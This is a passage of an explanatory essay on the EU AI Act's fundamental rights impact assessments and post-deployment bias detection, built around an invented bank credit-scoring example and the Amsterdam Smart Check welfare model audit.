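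Mantelero starts by identifying the rights at stake, often several. An AI system for personalised medicine, for instance, can affect the right to health and the right to non-discrimination if its data under-represent some groups. A companion robot in a school may affect the right to education, the rights of the child and freedom of thought, because it may suggest values to the children who talk to it.

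The assessor then rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the method uses no numerical scores and does not average the results across rights.

In an earlier version, which Mantelero published with Maria Samantha Esposito in 2021, each rating had two parts. Likelihood combined the probability of harm with exposure, meaning how much of the relevant population the harm could reach. Severity combined the gravity of the harm with the effort people would need to overcome it. If a bank refuses an overdraft but can grant it the next day, the harm is less severe than if it refuses a mortgage and a family loses the house they wanted to buy.

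Averaging the risk scores for different rights can hide a serious risk to one of them. Suppose a system poses a low risk to three rights and a very high risk to a fourth. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 1.75, which is below medium, so the deployer could report a modest overall risk. Courts do not offset rights in this way when they apply Article 52(1) of the Charter, and separate ratings at least keep the assessment compatible with their approach.

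Assessors still have discretion when the ratings are separate. The exposure rating depends on whom the assessor counts as the relevant population. Suppose a bank receives 40,000 loan applications a year, and 400 come from people whose careers were interrupted by serious illness. If the scoring system treats all 400 unfairly, the harm reaches 1% of all applicants but 100% of that group. A bank that forgets to name the group under element (c) will probably rate the harm low under element (d). Using four verbal levels avoids the false precision of a figure such as 2.37, but assessors can still disagree about where "medium" ends and "high" begins.

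Deployers can already get software for this kind of work. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a free desktop program from the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, for rating four risk indicators for each affected right. Such a program can ensure that the assessor rates every right, but not that the ratings are correct.

### A bank's credit-scoring system

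Suppose a bank has bought a scoring system from a provider and plans to use it for three years. The bank expects 40,000 applications for personal loans a year, half of them from women. The system estimates the probability that each applicant will default. The bank automatically refuses the 6,000 applicants with the worst scores, assuming that an exception in Article 22 of the GDPR allows this. Loan officers decide the borderline cases, and the rest receive an offer. All the figures and ratings in this example are invented.

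This description covers elements (a) and (b). For element (c), the bank lists the applicants, including women, people with short credit histories and people who have been seriously ill. It also lists co-borrowers, because the decision affects them too, even though the system may not score them.

| Right | What could happen | Likelihood | Severity | What loan officers can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
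| Data protection | The file contains another person's debts | Medium | High | Correct the error, if they see the file before the refusal |
| Non-discrimination | The system refuses women who would repay more often than such men | High | High | Very little in single cases |
| Privacy | The system infers illness from payments to clinics | Low | Very high | Very little, because they see only the score |
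| Effective remedy | An applicant cannot challenge a refusal because nobody can explain it | Medium | Medium | Explain and reconsider, if the system shows its reasons |

#### Another person's debts

An officer can find a mistaken debt by comparing names and dates of birth or by asking the applicant. Suppose 200 applications a year contain this error, and officers find 80% of the errors in the files they review. The bank might want to claim that oversight removes 80% of the risk.

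But another person's debts worsen an applicant's score, so the bank will automatically refuse many of these applications. If it refuses 120 this way, officers see only the other 80 and correct 64. Oversight then removes 32% of the errors, and 136 applicants still have the wrong debts in their files when the bank decides. The claim becomes credible if an officer also checks the file before each automatic refusal, which would raise corrections to 160. At ten minutes per file, checking 6,000 refusals takes 1,000 hours a year, somewhat more than half a full-time job.

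It may be cheaper for the bank to have the software compare the identity details before it calculates a score. This could stop most of the errors without anyone having to notice them. The officers would then deal with the mismatches that the software cannot resolve.

#### Women who would have repaid

Suppose 90% of applicants of each sex, 18,000 men and 18,000 women a year, would repay. The system refuses 8% of these men (1,440) and 10% of these women (1,800). It refuses 360 more women than men mainly because one criterion lowers the score of people who have worked part-time.

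The bank should rate the likelihood as "high", even though the difference is only 2% of the women who would repay. The criterion lowers the score of every woman who has worked part-time, whether or not she loses a loan, and most women who are refused never find out why.

Human oversight is not a credible answer here, because officers could review all 6,000 refusals and still not know which applicants would have repaid. Even if the bank writes "trained staff review borderline decisions" in element (e), the rating for non-discrimination should not change.

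The bank needs other measures. It can ask the provider how well the system performs for men and for women, since Article 13 requires the instructions to include results for specific groups where appropriate. Such results usually cover only past borrowers, not the applicants whom lenders refused. The bank can also run the system on its own past applications before using it on new ones, ask for a version without the part-time criterion, or choose a different product. If the criterion does not predict default much better than income and existing debts do, the bank will find its use hard to justify.

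#### Illness and explanations

Loan officers who see only a score cannot tell that payments to a clinic contributed to it. The bank should find this out from the provider and have the data removed. The EU's new consumer credit directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, prohibits the use of health data and other special categories of personal data in creditworthiness assessments. The person at the bank who decides what data to buy can usefully intervene, well before any loan officer sees an application.

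Oversight is more promising for the right to a remedy. The same directive gives consumers a right to human intervention when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. They can ask for an explanation, give their view and request a review. An officer can provide the explanation and a real review, but only if the software shows which factors mattered and the bank lets the officer change the result.

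After these measures, the bank could reasonably lower its ratings for data protection, privacy and the right to a remedy. If it does nothing about the part-time criterion, the rating for non-discrimination stays high. Mantelero's method keeps that rating visible. Averaging three low ratings and one high one would give 1.5 on the four-point scale, and the bank's management might never discuss the women.

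### What organisations know about rights

A bank must know a risk exists before it can rate it. FRA (2025) used 38 interviews in five EU countries to study how organisations deal with risks to fundamental rights in practice. It found that many of those who develop, sell and use AI in high-risk areas "do not know how to systematically assess or mitigate" these risks, and that few are aware of the full range of rights a system can affect.

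Thirty-eight interviews cannot show how common this is across the EU. FRA also finished them before the high-risk rules applied and, according to its press release, before the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Some organisations will presumably learn once they have a deadline and a template. Still, the findings suggest that many of the first assessments will cover data protection at length and little else, because the teams writing them think of AI risks mainly in those terms.

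They also make the place of oversight in Article 27 more worrying. An organisation that does not know how to mitigate a risk will find human oversight already listed on the form. It can write that a human makes the final decision without analysing the system, and this sounds reassuring to managers and authorities. In the credit example, human review would partly address the mistaken debts but not the problem affecting the women, and someone reading the form could not tell which problem it addressed.

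FRA still argues that rights assessments lead to better technology, and its director, Sirpa Rautio, calls them "good practice and good for business". This argument is most convincing where a harm also costs the deployer money. The bank loses interest on every loan it wrongly refuses, so it has a reason to find the 3,240 refused applicants who would have repaid, but less reason to check how many of them are women.

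### Whether an assessment can stop a harmful use

The most serious criticism is that Article 27 does not forbid using a system after a bad assessment result. A bank could write that its system will probably discriminate, notify the authority and start using it the next day. Parliament's version would have forbidden this, and under the GDPR the bank must at least consult the data protection authority first if a high risk remains.

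In practice the bank would be taking a considerable legal risk. An assessment that rates discrimination as highly likely could itself trigger the duty to suspend use under Article 26(5). Equality law also applies, and if a woman who sues the bank can obtain the assessment, she could use it to show that the bank predicted what happened to her. The market surveillance authority already has the results. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documents through that authority under the rules the Omnibus amended.

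But if an honest assessment can serve as evidence against the bank, the bank's lawyers will prefer a vague one. Since the deployer assesses itself, it can usually find a way to rate the risk "medium". To give deployers a reason to be candid, an authority would have to read some of the assessments closely and compare them with actual outcomes.

Affected people could notice what the deployer leaves out, but Article 27 does not require anyone to consult them. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, where appropriate. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the duty for its limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards". It calls for active participation and for transparency mechanisms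 that let others check what deployers do.

Consultation would have helped in the credit example. An organisation that advises people with debts may well know that lenders mix up files of people with similar names, and a women's organisation would probably ask about part-time work. Both could tell the bank which refusal rates to calculate, although neither could calculate the 8% and 10% figures itself. A requirement to consult would take up small councils' time, so it would make sense to let councils that use the same tool share one consultation.

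Supporters of the FRIA can cite a Finnish case as an example of what an assessment before first use might prevent. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the credit company Svea Ekonomi, which had refused a man credit for an online purchase. The company had scored him on his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence without examining his income or payment record. He would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal prohibited the practice and imposed a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the ban.

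Anyone who had listed the system's inputs and asked which groups they affected would have found this problem in an afternoon, without needing statistics on thousands of applicants or relying on a loan officer to notice it. The part-time criterion is harder to assess, because it is neutral on its face and the bank must measure its effect. A FRIA can still require someone to ask about it while the bank can choose another product, before the first 360 women have lost a loan. The company that uses the ranking tool to hire staff has no such duty, although its recruiters are no better placed than the loan officers to see the pattern.

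## Detecting and correcting harm to groups after deployment

A private employer does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but its files will eventually show whether the ranking tool shortlists fewer women, once someone sorts the results by sex. Under the AI Act, the provider, the deployer and several authorities each hold part of the information needed to detect such a disparity, and each has different duties to act on it.

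### Bias in the provider's data

The provider has the first opportunity to notice a problem. Article 10, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, requires it to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must suit the people and setting the system is intended for. If the provider trained the ranking tool on past hiring decisions by engineering firms, it can check how many successful applicants had worked part-time, which its customers cannot do because they don't have the training data.

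However, the provider cannot see a future employer's applicants before selling the system. A tool that shortlists men and women equally in the test data may still produce a gap at a hospital where far more women than men have worked part-time. Article 10 covers the data used to build and test the system but does not expressly require anyone to repeat the examination for bias on results from actual use. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 15 requires the provider to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, for instance when a tool learns from interviews with candidates it shortlisted.

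### Sensitive data under Article 4a

Comparing ethnic groups requires knowing applicants' ethnicity. The GDPR generally prohibits processing such "special categories" of data, which also include health, religion and sexual orientation. The old Article 10(5) of the AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus replaced it with Article 4a, which extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. Sex and age are not special categories, so an employer can compare men and women under the ordinary rules of the GDPR, without relying on Article 4a.

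If a hospital suspects that the tool ranks nurses from ethnic minorities too low, it may use data on ethnicity only when this is "strictly necessary" and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. An anonymous survey would show how many applicants belong to each group, but not how the tool ranked them. The hospital could therefore argue that it needs to link each applicant's answer to their ranking, using a code instead of a name. It must also restrict access to the data and its re-use, keep it secure and record why it needed the data.

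Two further conditions make it harder to follow up on the result. The hospital is not allowed to give other parties access to the data, so it could tell the provider that the tool shortlisted 30% of one group and 18% of another, but it could not send the records behind these figures. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. To check a year later whether the correction still works, it would have to ask new applicants for the same kind of data.

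Article 4a(2) expressly creates no obligation for deployers to look for bias. It also does not require applicants to answer questions about their ethnicity. If applicants who fear discrimination decline to answer, a comparison between ethnic groups may leave out the people it was meant to protect.

*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position by EDRi, Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and other civil-society organisations, objects to the wider permission because it could make the use of sensitive data in AI normal instead of exceptional. The organisations consider pseudonymisation insufficient because advanced AI tools can re-identify people. They are also concerned about systems that are not high-risk, where authorities have fewer means of noticing misuse. These are good reasons to enforce the strict-necessity condition, but a complete ban would leave many ethnic disparities unmeasured.

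### Logs and results during use

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs must help identify risks and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. They do not have to include anyone's sex or ethnicity, so an employer may need to match them with its job application files to check for harm to a group.

For remote biometric identification, the minimum logs required by the Act include the input data for searches that led to a match, but not for other searches. A football stadium that keeps only the minimum therefore has no record of people who passed the cameras without a match, and it needs that record to compare error rates between groups.

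Under Article 26(6), deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short to detect a disparity. If an employer has 20 vacancies a year and 20 applicants of each sex per vacancy, six months of logs would cover 200 men and 200 women. A test at the usual 5% level would detect the six-point gap from the recruitment example only about 27% of the time. The employer can avoid this by adding the results to a running total for each sex before it deletes the logs.

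### How the provider learns of a disparity

After a system is sold, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act's requirements. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, but deployers need only inform the provider "where relevant". An employer that finds a gap may also choose not to report it, for the same legal reasons that could lead a bank to write a vague FRIA.

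The provider would benefit greatly from pooling its customers' results. An employer that fills ten vacancies a year may receive only 200 applications from women, but five such employers would together receive 1,000, enough to test for a six-point gap with reasonable statistical power. If the provider runs the tool on its own servers, it may already hold the rankings, though it will usually need the employers' agreement to analyse them for its own purposes.

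Pooling can also produce a gap between groups that exists at no single employer. Suppose a hospital shortlists 10% of its 100 female and 20 male applicants, and an engineering firm shortlists 50% of its 20 female and 100 male applicants. Each shortlists women and men at the same rate, but together they shortlist 20 of 120 women (17%) and 52 of 120 men (43%), because most of the men applied to the engineering firm, which shortlists a larger share of its applicants. The provider therefore needs separate results for each employer.

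Article 72 does not mention groups, so no provision clearly requires anyone to compare outcomes between groups during use. There is a good argument that the provider must do so anyway, because Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate risks to fundamental rights using its monitoring data. In recruitment, it can hardly evaluate the risk of discrimination without results for different groups.

The Commission could settle this in its template for the monitoring plan. Under the original Act, it had to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to recruitment tools. The Commission can still use the template to ask providers how they will obtain results by group, but because the template is only guidance, a provider would not breach the Act merely by ignoring the question.

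### When discrimination is a serious incident

Under Article 3(49)(c), an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report it to the market surveillance authority within 15 days of when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of it. The limit is two days if the incident is also a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several member states. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the causes until it has told the authority.

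For medical devices such as the insulin pump, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of rights. Medical device law already requires manufacturers to report serious incidents that injure patients.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would considerably narrow providers' reporting duty, limiting it to breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The Commission gives three examples: a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of a different ethnic background.

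The Commission wants to spare authorities reports that require no action, but it also describes Article 73 as an early warning system that should reveal "potentially harmful patterns". If 20 employers each reported one wrongful rejection by the same tool, an authority might see a pattern that no single employer could see. Under the large-scale requirement, however, someone has to discover the pattern before there is anything to report.

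It is also unclear whether a constant disadvantage counts as an incident. The Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a tool that has always scored women slightly lower does not deviate from its usual performance. But the Commission also lists "misclassifications" as incidents, and one of its examples of indirect harm is a tool that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender. Consistent discrimination should therefore count, although a provider could dispute this.

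A provider that states equal accuracy for men and women in its technical documentation is in a weaker position, because the Commission treats a failure to reach the stated performance as a malfunction. This gives providers a reason not to state figures for each group.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many terms in the definition of a "serious incident" are undefined or vague, which makes it difficult to set up reporting procedures. The Omnibus left the definition unchanged. The 15-day limit also gives employers a reason not to compare results for men and women, because an employer that never does so will probably never become aware of an incident.

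### What authorities can see and order

A market surveillance authority may act on a complaint, for example from a trade union, without waiting for an incident report. If it has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk to fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system's compliance and cooperate with the national bodies that protect those rights. Article 74 gives it full access to the provider's documentation and to the data sets used in development. It can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other tests have proved insufficient.

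Article 77 gives equality bodies and similar authorities access to any documentation that exists under the Act for Annex III systems, if they need it for their work. Under the original Act, they could request it directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since the Omnibus, they must request it from that authority, which must get it from the provider or deployer if necessary. EDRi and its partners fear delays and weaker independent oversight, particularly of police and migration systems, though they acknowledge that fundamental-rights bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws. The Omnibus also adds a duty of mutual assistance, which may help a small equality body that a large provider would otherwise ignore.

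The equality body can obtain only documents that already exist. If neither the provider nor the employer has compared the tool's results for men and women, there may be no document that shows the gap. Article 77(3) then allows the body to ask the market surveillance authority to test the system. The authority could submit 1,000 pairs of invented applications, identical except that one person in each pair has worked part-time. This would show how much the tool penalises part-time work without using any real applicant's data. To estimate the effect on women at a particular employer, the authority would still need to know how many of that employer's male and female applicants have worked part-time.

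If the system breaches the Act, the authority must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the system complies but still presents a risk to rights, Article 82 requires the authority to consult the relevant fundamental-rights body and then order the operator to remove the risk without undue delay. The Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified.

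Article 82 matters for disparities because a provider can follow every harmonised standard and still sell a tool with an unjustified part-time criterion. But market surveillance law defines a risk as potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose, so the authority must decide what discrimination is acceptable, the same question that Article 9 leaves to the provider. Article 82 also does not give the rejected women a new decision or compensation, so they need equality law to seek those remedies.

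### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam measured group disparities before the AI Act applied. From 2019 it developed Smart Check, a model to predict which welfare applications needed further investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations.

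The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and leaving out sex, nationality and age. The model flagged every application with a score above 0.56. The city first tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later calculated four measures of fairness for the original model in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

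| Measure | Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of all applicants did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | What share of all applicants did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | What share of applicants who needed no investigation did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | What share of its flags were wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

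On the first three measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. On the fourth, it treated Dutch applicants worse, because a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake. The reason is that the groups differed in how many applications staff considered worth investigating. This share follows from the table:

share worth investigating = 1 − (false positive share / false positive rate)

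The result is about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports explains that when these shares differ, reducing a disparity on one measure increases it on another. The shares are also uncertain because they depend on staff judgements that the city considered open to interpretation. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, that bias partly explains the 60%.

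The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would bear the same burden of wrongful investigations. By this measure, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The caseworkers' own screening had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

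To correct the model, the city changed the training weights of past cases. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to those of people with a Western nationality and less to those of people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for the remaining cases. This made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. The city did not try to correct other disparities, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

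#### What the pilot showed

In spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. This time it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, since more than half of the training cases were worth investigating while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias reversed.

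Chance may have contributed to the 22% difference. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if the model treated both sexes equally. If it wrongly flagged more people overall, the same 22% difference would be stronger evidence of unequal treatment. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing but accepted that the city could not say for certain the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project.

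#### The caseworkers' part

The model flagged applications for possible investigation, but staff decided who received benefits. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, an enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application needed investigation. If it did, a second officer investigated it, and an employee from another department made the final decision. Staff could also refer unflagged applications for investigation. The city also planned work instructions and training to prevent staff from relying too much on the model.

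An officer could protect an applicant by dismissing an unjustified flag before anyone visited the applicant's home. But no officer could discover from individual files that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. The project team found this by adding up the officers' judgements for each group, so the officers helped detect the disparity mainly by supplying reliable judgements.

It is unclear how far the city could compare the model with its staff during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, which made the comparison impossible. Without a separate human screening, the city would also have known little about the errors the model missed.

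Amsterdam was unusually well placed to find the problem because it had the training data, the model, the results and official records on applicants' nationality and sex. Under the AI Act's definitions, it would have been both provider and deployer. With the ranking tool, the provider and the employer each lack some of this information, and neither has to supply what the other is missing.

### The case for group review, and its costs

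Amsterdam's own team found the reversal within months. Lighthouse Reports, an outside auditor, made a further finding by testing how the model treated parents. The city said it had not looked at whether applicants had children. Rotterdam, by contrast, told journalists that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF had never audited its model for bias.

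The audit took eight months, partly because data protection law prevented Amsterdam from handing over individual records. Instead, the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned only totals for each group. This method could also work for the ranking tool, since an auditor could examine an employer's results without receiving any applicant's file. But the auditor has to trust whoever runs the tests. Amsterdam could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, although the journalists saw no sign that it had manipulated the figures.

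Small samples limit auditors too. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting the bias against migrants in general would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. Each further division leaves fewer people to compare. It also adds tests, and with them false alarms. An auditor who runs eight independent tests at the 5% level on a completely fair system has a 34% chance of finding at least one apparent disparity:

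1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

The auditor can use a stricter level for each test, but will then miss more real disparities.

Even with enough data, people may disagree about the measure. Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that numbers alone cannot show whether a distinction is justified. There are also many ways to make a system select equal numbers of men and women, and some may have little to do with why equality was wanted. The city's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, questioned the project as a whole. It persuaded the city to remove some variables, including age. But it wrote in March 2022 that the experiment was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that no comparison between groups could have answered.

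Correction also takes time. Eighteen months passed between the first biased results in May 2022 and the end of the project, which cost the city an estimated €535,000. If a recruitment provider took as long to fix the six-point gap, an employer with 2,000 female applicants a year would shortlist about 180 fewer women in that time. The employer can prevent this by suspending the tool as soon as it has good evidence of the gap.

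Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that this screening was biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. The AI Act would not require such a report, because it does not cover decisions that people make without AI.
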